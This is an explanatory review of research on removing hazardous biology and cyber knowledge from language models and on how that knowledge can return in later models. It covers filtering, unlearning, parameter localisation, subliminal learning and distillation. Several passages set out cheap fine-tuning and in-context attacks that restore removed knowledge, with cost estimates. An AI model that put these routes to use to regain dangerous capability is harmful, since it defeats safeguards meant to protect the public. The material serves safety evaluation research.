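# Testing whether hazardous knowledge removed from one AI model has returned in the next

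## What does it mean for removed knowledge to return in a new model?

Large language models learn from text collected across the internet, some of which relates to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Some developers try to build models that lack this knowledge, rather than models that have it but refuse to share it. Removal means any step meant to leave a model without certain knowledge or skills. Developers often replace their models with new ones trained on new data, so they have to check whether each new model also lacks the knowledge.

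For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), EleutherAI, a research group that trains and publishes open models, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the group first removed documents about dangerous biology. It then tested all the models on WMDP-Bio, about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on background knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The best filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing, and they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general ability.

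The second half of the case is imaginary. A year later, the group crawls the web again, runs the old filter over the results, and trains a larger successor on what is left. The new model answers 40% of the questions correctly. The crawl may have held documents of a kind the filter could not detect, or the larger model may be better at ruling out wrong answers with ordinary textbook biology. The score alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

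"Return" is also a slightly odd word, because the successor shares no parameters with its predecessor. If the successor has the knowledge, it acquired it for the first time. The word applies to the developer's line of models, in which a model without the knowledge was followed by one that has it.

### How a model is made, and where removal can act

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer first collects and cleans text. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjusts its parameters to reduce its mistakes. Pretraining gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model using smaller sets of chosen examples (fine-tuning) and rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning). Finally, the developer connects the model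 to a chat interface, search tools and content filters, releases it, and keeps updating it.

Developers can remove knowledge earliest by filtering the text before a model trains on it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text, to score every document for harmfulness. They dropped everything above a threshold and pretrained a new model from scratch on the remainder. Setting the threshold too low also removes harmless chemistry and biology. EleutherAI first checked documents against a list of about 6,000 telling terms, which takes less computation than a classifier, and in its two-stage version sent only documents with two or more of those terms on to a classifier. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens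 and left the rest of the document in place. Using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, they reduced the unwanted ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to the wanted ones.

Unlearning starts from a model that has already read the material. Its target has an exact definition, which Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, set out. Let q be the distribution of outputs from an ideal model, one retrained from the beginning without the text to be forgotten. Unlearning looks for a distribution p that makes the distance D(p, q) as small as possible, without paying for the retraining. The best-known method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the unwanted text. Since this tends to damage everything else as well, developers usually add a second term:

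L = −(training loss on the text to forget) + λ × (training loss on the text to keep)

Minimising L makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text and holds it steady on the rest, with λ setting the balance.

A newer family of methods trains the model on the dangerous text but controls which parameters store the knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced the idea, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) refined it. The researchers reserve a small group of parameters for the removed domain. Text that a classifier flags as dangerous can change only this group. On text known to be safe, the model runs with the group set to zero, so that the other parameters learn to work without it. Text that nobody can label with confidence changes all the parameters. After training, the researchers set the reserved group to zero permanently. The advantage over filtering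 is that dangerous text the classifier misses still tends to change mostly the reserved group, whereas nothing later removes what a model learns from a document that a filter missed.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own module, which the developer can switch off for most customers and leave on for a laboratory with a legitimate need. The developer's files still contain the knowledge when a module is off, so any test for it has to specify which modules were running. These results are still research-scale, from models of up to 5 billion parameters, whereas commercial developers already filter their data.

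The mildest form of removal is declining to add something in the first place, for instance by leaving practice on hacking tasks out of post-training. In its July 2026 evaluation report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described the model as general-purpose and "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". It had gone somewhat further with Claude Opus 4.7, reporting in the April 2026 announcement that it had experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities.

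### Removal against refusal

Most familiar safeguards leave hazardous knowledge in the model. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, and an output classifier is a separate program that blocks answers that look dangerous. Roland and colleagues stress that both leave the underlying capability intact. Someone who talks or trains the model out of its refusals can then use that capability. EleutherAI bases its argument for filtering on this weakness, since a model that never learned how to build a bomb is of little use to a bomber even if it never refuses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes the same distinction but adds that a model without the knowledge in its parameters may still find it through an online search tool.

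Developers usually combine removing hazardous knowledge with safeguards such as refusal training. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for its open gpt-oss models and then taught them refusal in post-training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities and also released it with safeguards that block dangerous cyber requests. Combining the methods is sensible, but it complicates testing because a low score from the released version can come from missing knowledge or from a refusal. Testers therefore prefer a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training.

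Unlearning may remove knowledge or only suppress it. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by intention. Some, such as gradient ascent, aim to erase the knowledge, while others accept that it may remain inside the model and only stop it from showing in the output. They also review findings that many methods intended to erase knowledge behave in practice like those that suppress it. If that is right, a predecessor can score low on the removed domain without having lost much of the knowledge, and the "return" in a successor may only mean that the knowledge is no longer suppressed.

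### The regression test, turned round

Software engineers have long rerun a fixed set of tests after every change to a program, to check that what worked before still works. They do this because old faults come back. Someone can undo a repair by restoring an older file. A repair can also be so narrow that it holds only in the case that prompted it, or a team that redesigns a component can repeat the original mistake. When engineers fix a bug, good practice is to write a test that exposes it and rerun that test after later changes.

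Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, applies the routine to products built on language models, whose behaviour can change when the provider releases a new model version, even if the product's own code stays the same. But Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied a case of toxicity detection and concluded that regression testing needs fundamental changes for language models. Correctness is defined differently than in ordinary software, small changes to a prompt can change the result, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Testers therefore have to compare scores over many questions, because the result on a single question means little.

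In ordinary software, a regression means that something that used to work no longer does. When knowledge has been removed from a model, a regression is a higher score on a test of that knowledge, because the developer hopes the model will keep failing the test.

General improvement helps a program pass an ordinary regression test, but it pushes a model towards failing a test for returned knowledge, because almost anything that makes a model better at science questions may also raise its score on dangerous ones. Mistakes in the testing may also be harder to notice. When an engineer sets up an ordinary regression test badly, the program usually fails it and somebody investigates. But if a tester words the biology questions badly, or runs them on a version of the model that refuses to answer, the result is the low score everyone wanted, and quite possibly nobody looks further.

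### What a successor inherits

A developer can make a successor by training the predecessor further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a common way to keep large models current without repeating pretraining, and notes that it lets capabilities accumulate from one round to the next. Such a successor starts with the predecessor's gap in knowledge. How much of the gap survives depends on the new data and the type of removal. When EleutherAI trained its models further on harmless encyclopedia text, a safeguard added after pretraining broke down, while the filtered models gained nothing on WMDP-Bio. Developers may also fill the gap on purpose. Roland and colleagues discuss "model branching", in which a developer pretrains a base model on filtered data and then fine-tunes separate copies, each on one sensitive subject.

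By contrast, a model trained from scratch starts with random parameter values, so nothing inside its predecessor carries over. Developers have to repeat the unlearning and the zeroing of reserved parameters. The new model inherits only the filtering software and the recipe, which consists of the choice of data sources, the thresholds, and the list of things to leave out.

For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had made for GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o's pretraining data ran up to October 2023. The gpt-oss models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so the filters also had to work on eight months of newer text. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well they worked. EleutherAI, citing the gpt-oss card as an example, complained that no model provider discloses its filtering methods,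 the amount of data removed, or a precise measure of the effect on the model.

Training recipes also change between generations, sometimes for the better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the developers of Beam, a language model, filtered sexual content and personal data out of its pretraining text, and it announces that later filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. A successor to Beam could well have less knowledge of a dangerous subject than Beam does.

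### Three questions for one score

Testers can ask whether a successor's score on the removed domain is higher than its predecessor's, whether it is higher than the removal should allow, and whether it crosses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer's safety framework has tied to stronger protections. The answers can differ because each question compares the score with a different standard.

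The comparison with the predecessor is the easiest, as it needs only two scores obtained under the same conditions. Deciding what score the removal should allow is much harder. In principle, the standard is the ideal model of Ren and colleagues, which was never trained on the material, but nobody has that model. Testers use substitutes, such as an unfiltered twin, or a control domain of related harmless questions that shows how much the model has improved in general. Chance is a poor substitute because it can make filtering look like a failure. The filtered model of Chen and colleagues scored 30.8%, above the 25% expected from guessing, but its unfiltered twin scored only 33.7%.

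The imaginary successor scores 40%. If an unfiltered twin of the same size would score 42%, the filter did almost nothing. If the twin would score 75%, the filter still keeps out most of what it should, and general improvement becomes a more plausible explanation for the rise since the predecessor, which is the same in both cases. Neither result would show whether the model could give an attacker serious help, because WMDP-Bio covers only background knowledge.

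Whether removed knowledge has returned depends on the answer to the second question, and the answers to the other two are weak evidence of it. A score can stay level from one model to the next because the removal had already failed in the predecessor. A small model can fall below every threshold without any removal, and a very capable one might cross a threshold through general ability even though its filter worked as designed. OpenAI's published tests of gpt-oss-120b addressed the threshold. The company found that the model did not reach its "High" level in biology or cyber, even after its own staff had fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could. It also concluded that a release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Neither finding shows how much the reused filter contributed.

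Claude Opus 5 is the clearest real example of answers that differ. It scores higher on cyber capabilities than Claude Opus 4.8, and Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had withheld cyber-focused training from that model too. It falls short of Claude Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model, but the gap varies by task. Quartz reports that Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but turned them into working exploits in 4 challenges, compared with 13. It is less clear whether the score rose more than the removal should allow. Anthropic thinks the skill "likely" reflects general gains rather than targeted training, which is plausible. But it is hard to say what score would have been too high, because a developer that only leaves training out has not committed to any particular score.

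## How much does removal take away, and what does it cost to restore?

A developer can measure what filtering removes by training a filtered and an unfiltered model of the same size, with the same amount of training, and comparing their scores. The developer then also knows what score to expect from the filtered model. Training both models doubles the cost of pretraining, and the published pairs are small compared with commercial models. These pairs still provide the most direct measurements of removal, and later tests of a successor must use those measurements as a baseline.

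### How a drop of 2.9 points becomes 33%

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of what they call medium-sized models, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. They then tested both on four-option WMDP questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it, each plus or minus 0.4 points.

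The researchers report this as a reduction of 33%. The plain difference is 2.9 points, which is about 9% of 33.7. To get from there to 33%, they first subtract the 25 points that a model would earn by guessing, and then compare what is left:

relative score = (accuracy with filtering − chance) / (accuracy without filtering − chance)

= (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

A relative score of 1 means the filter changed nothing, and 0 means the filtered model does no better than guessing. At 0.67, the filtered model keeps two-thirds of its twin's advantage over guessing.

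Subtracting chance is reasonable because points won by luck don't reflect knowledge, but it leaves a small denominator. The unfiltered twin scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the filter had little to remove, and small errors in either score change the result considerably. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty in the 33% is between five and six percentage points. A short test could easily miss a drop this small.

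At the filtering threshold that Chen and colleagues chose, none of the harmless abilities they tested (general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, prose and code) fell significantly. Natural science fell most when they filtered too aggressively, and the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds. For prose and code they used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. They defined the relative score as 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the twin's, so 1 again means no change.

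The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary science exam questions, and a helpful-only version of it wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The best classifier on these documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, prompted with written rules on what counts as harmful. Its F1 score was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of the documents it flags that are harmful. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

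Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so the researchers scanned the corpus with the small classifier. In one variant, they added the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier as a second step. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the score on hazardous questions, but adding the second step made the score slightly higher than with no filtering.

Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. An answer to an exam question stays on its subject, whereas a web page may mix a hazardous passage with unrelated text. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt and easier for a model to learn from examples. The experiment does not separate these explanations. It also does not show that the prompted classifier is worse, because that classifier never filtered a corpus by itself. But the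 result does undermine the practice of judging a filter by its classifier's accuracy. The F1 scores were misleading here, and the researchers discovered this only by training models on the filtered text.

### The same filter, measured with two kinds of question

EleutherAI's models lost more than Anthropic's, but how much more depends on the form of the questions. A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, so EleutherAI prepared two stricter versions. The first excludes every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. Instead, the testers compute the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable as its choice.

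On the first version, which shows the answer options, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the four filtered models scored between 34% and 37%. On the second, which does not show them, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered models scored between 24.4% and 26.8%. By Anthropic's formula, the strictest filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the first version and all of it on the second. The study's best-known result, near-chance scores after filtering, therefore comes from questions without visible options. When a filtered model can compare the options, it can still rule some of them out, perhaps using ordinary biology.

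Filtering hardly changed the models' general abilities. The unfiltered model scored 44.9% on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and the filtered models scored between 43.2% and 44.8%. The strictest filter discarded 8.4% of the pretraining documents, because EleutherAI preferred removing too much to missing hazardous material. The most computationally demanding version of the filter added less than 1% to the total computation.

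It is hard to say why EleutherAI's drop was so much larger than Anthropic's. EleutherAI's unfiltered model had more hazardous knowledge to begin with, the tests differed, and Anthropic did not publish its model's size or how much text it discarded.

EleutherAI also tried combining filtering with teaching models false biology. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with deliberate errors, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. It found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training the filtered models on these documents often raised their scores, even though false documents should not teach correct answers. EleutherAI suspects that the biological style of the text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If so, a model's score on the removed domain can rise without the model learning any of the removed facts.

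### Why the gap widens in larger models

A successor is often larger than its predecessor, and a single pair of twins cannot show how a filter's effect changes with model size. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, removing medicine while trying to keep biology. They tested two forms of token filtering. In one, the model receives the medical tokens as input but does not learn to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder replaces the medical tokens, so the model neither receives them nor learns to predict them.

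Their main measure is a slowdown in compute, the amount of calculation used in training. They measure how badly a filtered model predicts medical text, then estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with document filtering did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the compute. With token removal, the equivalent was less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

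The factor of 7,000 is less certain than it looks, because it seems to depend on extending the trend for unfiltered models well below the smallest one trained. The researchers say their models span two orders of magnitude in compute, while a factor of 7,000 is nearly four. The direction of the effect is better supported, because both kinds of filtering had more effect as the models grew, and other tests of the largest models supported this. After filtering, these models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. In free-text answers about health, the token-filtered models were between ten and twenty times less correct than the unfiltered one, according to the two figures the paper gives. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, the neighbouring subject, but did not reduce it in more distant subjects.

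Roland and colleagues saw the same widening between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, and offer a speculative explanation. A small model gets better at virology papers mostly by getting better at English and scientific prose, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its improvement has to come from virology itself, and a filtered model has no virology to learn from. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above.

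The most detailed figures come from biological models rather than language models. Protein language models learn by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Developers usually publish these models openly, and some first filter viral sequences out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, also filtered out viral sequences, though a collaboration that includes Scale AI reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using four nested data filters. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest removed all viral proteins and closely related proteins from other organisms.

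One test measures how well a model predicts the effects of mutations on a protein. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the model ranks the mutations in the same order as laboratory measurements do. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models. It rose by 0.071 for the models trained without any viral proteins, or 36% as much, with a confidence interval from 13% to 60%. On other proteins, the two groups gained nearly the same amount, 0.232 and 0.231.

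The filtered models' scores rose with size, like that of the imaginary successor, but comparison with the twins shows that the filter prevented nearly two-thirds of the improvement. In absolute terms, it prevented more at 3 billion parameters than at any smaller size. At least in this kind of model, then, a larger successor's score would rise even with a working filter.

The loss was uneven across viral families. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the damage to the guessing of hidden letters, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. On mutations, retroviruses were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any drop, and two other families barely changed. The unfiltered models performed best on retroviruses, so filtering had the most to take away there. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as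 many entries as the narrowest but had only about 1.6 times the effect. These results come from one training run per model. Maiwald and colleagues also stopped training well before the original developers of this model family did, and they expect longer training to widen the gaps.

### When the filter misses some of the text

Labels are never complete, and missing labels weaken localisation, which reserves a group of parameters for the removed domain, less than they weaken filtering. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. That share fell as they increased the model's size from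 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Roland and colleagues hid half the labels in a larger experiment, with models of 800 million parameters. They scored each model by the fraction of its full training that the unfiltered twin would need to match the model on the removed subjects, so a lower score means more thorough removal. Filtering scored 0.85 and localisation 0.60. With complete labels, the two methods scored about the same.

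With localisation, Shilov and colleagues needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance in a test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Both they and Roland and colleagues measured how well models predict text and did not use hazardous questions. Roland and colleagues do not know whether post-training would preserve or erode the separation.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

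Researchers usually measure how durable the removal is by how much training on the removed subject the filtered model needs to catch up with its unfiltered twin. The published experiments stopped this training at different points.

| Study | Largest model | Further training on the removed subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | 85 to 92 million tokens | Filtered and localised models caught up |
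| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | Filtered models caught up |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens | Little of the gap closed at the largest size |
| EleutherAI | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | Filtered models still resisted |

EleutherAI's attack ran for about 10,000 training steps on 24,453 papers collected by the makers of WMDP. Safeguards added after pretraining, such as unlearning, usually fail within several hundred steps. In the University of Oxford (2025) announcement, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, acknowledging that 10,000 steps is not a great deal and that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

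Maiwald and colleagues put the price of that attack at about 50 dollars. EleutherAI had reported that four runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so one run takes somewhat less than 10 chip-hours. Maiwald and colleagues say that recovering the lost performance takes 10,000 steps, but EleutherAI reported that the model resisted the attack up to that point, not that it had recovered by then. The 50 dollars therefore covers only the attack that EleutherAI ran, and a complete restoration could cost more.

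They did measure complete restoration for their own protein models. The largest model cost the most to restore, at 47 to 79 dollars for 12 to 20 hours on an H100 chip. The restored models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gap that the training had closed.

EleutherAI argues that although computation is cheap, good data may be the real obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous material, which would be harder to collect and would require experts. This argument is reasonable for documents that few people could write, but much weaker for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of collecting them out of their estimate for that reason. EleutherAI admits that nobody has worked out how good the data would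 need to be. Its own attack also started from a ready-made collection, so the experiment did not test whether collecting the data is an obstacle.

Training on related harmless material can restore part of the ability too. Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model as it stood before any such training. On a second set of tests, the training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. EleutherAI's filtered models gained nothing from harmless encyclopedia text, most likely because that text had little to do with the removed subject. A successor would normally train on plenty of related science, so the protein result may be the better guide.

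The easiest way to restore the knowledge is to supply it in the prompt, which requires no training. EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers, then gave each model the abstract along with the question. The filtered models performed well. Only models with an additional safeguard, which scrambles the internal processing of the subject, failed to use the abstract. No defence worked when EleutherAI both trained the models further and gave them the abstracts. EleutherAI notes that someone who can give a model the right paper could often read it themselves. That limits how much the model adds, though a layperson may still need help to understand the paper.

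Estimates of how much better filtering holds up than unlearning also vary widely. In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, an unlearned model caught up after 13 million tokens, about a seventh of what the filtered models needed. Rathi and Radford tested the same unlearning method on models of 1.8 billion parameters. They found that restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. EleutherAI compared document filtering with other methods and claims an advantage of more than an order of magnitude. The experiments differ in subject, model size and filter, so it is not clear which of these explains the different results. Filtering did better in every experiment, but a developer cannot assume that its own document filter will have a tenfold advantage. The 7,000-fold slowdown does not apply to restoration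 either, because it describes how little the model learned during pretraining, not how long it would take to catch up.

### Does restoring a larger model cost more?

Two of the studies disagree about how model size affects the further training needed to catch up, measured as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need a larger one and noted the conflict.

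The two studies may disagree partly because they measure restoration as a share of different amounts of pretraining text. Rathi and Radford pretrained larger models on more text, roughly in proportion to their size, so their largest model was trained on about thirty times as much as their smallest. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. In Rathi and Radford's design, the share of pretraining tokens needed to restore the knowledge can fall while the number of tokens rises. If the share fell by a factor of ten, for example, the largest model would still need about three times as many tokens as the smallest. Both studies' results could then be consistent with larger models needing more tokens to restore the knowledge.

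There may also be a real difference. Maiwald and colleagues expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens because they learn more from each step. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind, and this second effect outweighed the first. It might not do so in language models. Roland and colleagues found that larger filtered models resisted recovery better, but they used the same half a million tokens of text at every model size, so the sample shrank relative to the pretraining corpus as the models grew.

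For anyone relying on a filter, the absolute amount of compute needed to restore a model matters more than the share. Restoring the protein models took less than half an exaFLOP (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters, between 4.1 and 4.6 at 650 million, and between 14 and 24 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues think the compute required could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Between their two largest sizes, however, it grew roughly in line with the number of parameters. If that continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost between 5,000 and 8,000 dollars. This is a long extrapolation from very few training runs, but on these figures the cost of compute alone would not stop a determined group.

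## How can a new model acquire what its predecessor lacked?

In those experiments, researchers restored the knowledge on purpose. A developer can also restore it by accident while training a successor, because the new model trains on new text, often with a changed training recipe, and works with better tools. Small experiments support some of the six routes below, while others rest on developers' own statements or on inference.

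### New text and an old filter

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and the model's knowledge runs to May 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026). Its pretraining text could therefore include papers and web pages that were only a few months old at release, some perhaps newer than the filter that screened them.

A filter that catches the same share of hazardous documents as before still misses more of them when the corpus grows. Suppose a corpus holds one million hazardous documents and the filter catches 95% of them, leaving 50,000. If the next corpus is three times as large and has the same share of hazardous documents, the same filter leaves 150,000. If the two million additional hazardous documents use newer vocabulary and the filter catches only 90% of those, it still catches more than 90% overall but leaves 250,000, five times as many as in the first corpus.

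New vocabulary most affects filters that begin with a list of terms. In EleutherAI's two-stage filter, about 92% of the documents contained too few of the listed terms to reach the classifier, so they went into the training data without further review. A paper that uses a new technical name, or a paraphrase in everyday words, could pass in the same way. This is an inference from the filter's design, since EleutherAI built it for a single corpus. OpenAI did reuse GPT-4o's filter for gpt-oss, so new terms could have passed through there.

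Hazardous text can also appear inside a harmless document. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French sentence. They found filtering highly sensitive to labelling errors. A developer with a weak classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text, though this also removes more harmless text. They found that lowering the threshold works well if the model gets enough pretraining.

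The experiment in which Roland and colleagues hid half the labels showed that a model learns a good deal from text that its filter missed. It is less clear how little text would be enough. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that pushes a model away from unwanted text during pretraining. In its experiments, a filtered model of about a billion parameters caught up with the unfiltered model after further training on 0.10 million tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. The filtered models of Shilov and colleagues needed 85 to 92 million tokens. The subjects and filters differ, and neither experiment used hazardous material. If the lower figure is the better guide, even a small amount of missed text matters, although a model probably learns less from text scattered through pretraining than from the same text all at once.

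### Conversations and feedback

Developers also train on what people send to their models. Anthropic's *Model Report* (2026), a page of summaries for its recent models, lists user data from feedback and bug reports, and data that users explicitly permitted for training, among the training data for Claude Haiku 5.5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic writes only that the mix "may also include" such data. For Claude Opus 5.5, it lists "user data" without qualification, while its list for Opus 5, two months earlier, includes none. The difference may only be in the wording, but taken literally, the lists mean that Anthropic added user data between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

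These statements from a developer describe where its data comes from. We can only infer whether hazardous knowledge comes with it. A predecessor that lacks the knowledge cannot write it into its own replies, so the knowledge would have to come from somewhere else in the conversation. For example, a user may paste in a paper, or a search tool may fetch one, and the model then discusses it. If the developer trains on that transcript, the successor can learn information that the predecessor had only as input. People whom a developer pays to attack its models are another possible source, because they press the models on the subjects the developer wants to keep out.

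Developers often already run classifiers over conversations to block dangerous requests, and they could reduce this risk by using the flags to drop those transcripts from the training data. Anthropic lists classification among its data-cleaning methods but does not specify what the classifiers look for, or at which stage of training it uses the conversations. A filter built for web pages may also perform worse on dialogue, which is short and informal and often refers to an attached document. Chen and colleagues saw a classifier fail to transfer from synthetic documents to real ones, and moving from web pages to conversations would be a similar change.

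### Text written by other models

Anthropic lists synthetic data from other, unnamed models among the training data for all four of these models. Developers use such text in both pretraining and post-training. If the model that generated it was trained on unfiltered data, its textbook-style explanations and worked exercises may state the removed knowledge plainly. A filter can catch some of this text, but filters that rely on a list of terms are poor at catching knowledge that has been rephrased.

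In distillation, a closely related practice, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student learns either from text that the teacher wrote or from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up its teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student sometimes then names the cat as its favourite animal. If hazardous knowledge could pass to a student this way, no filter applied to the text would detect it.

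*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one model can pass on a skill to another, which is closer to knowledge of a subject than a liking for cats is. The researchers trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of the outputs of a small neural network. The network's parameters were random, so no model could have learned its outputs from pretraining text. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed all digits and task-related words from them. A student built on the same base model trained on the teacher's probabilities for this text. The researchers scored both models by R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that a model's predictions account for. The teacher reached 0.92 and the student 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a simple linear formula fitted to the correct outputs. When the student trained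 only on the teacher's words, its R² was 0.00, although it had learned to answer in the right format.

Dubiński and colleagues had more success with a skill that the student already had in a weak form. When the student trained only on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, its score on counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when they trained only certain parameters in both models. This could matter when a developer makes a successor by further training an unlearned model, which may still hold the knowledge in a suppressed form. But nobody has shown such an effect with hazardous knowledge, and the researchers do not claim that their results apply to commercial training, where the datasets are larger and more varied.

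Researchers disagree about how similar teacher and student must be. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models. Dubiński and colleagues also found none when they tried letter counting. Blank and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), tested three animal preferences between an OLMo and a Qwen model in both directions and found no transfer either. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of training runs on small models and found transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, the student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did in 97% of runs, and the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage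 points. Between two model families, this happened in 14% of runs, and the median rise was 2.5 points.

Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their experiments the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters, and it usually faded when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the parameters, though in a model of only 160 million parameters. Subliminal learning therefore exists but is fragile, and it is weakest when the successor starts from random parameters. Plainly hazardous text from an unfiltered teacher looks like the larger risk.

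### When the teacher has unlearned

Distillation can also make a removal harder to reverse. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, with Korean as the unwanted knowledge, and a second model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs almost matched. In a relearning test, which trains a model briefly on the removed subject to see how fast it returns, the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly. A new model that started from random parameters and was trained to imitate the same English-only model relearned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Knowledge of Korean had evidently remained in the bilingual model's parameters, although its outputs did not reveal it.

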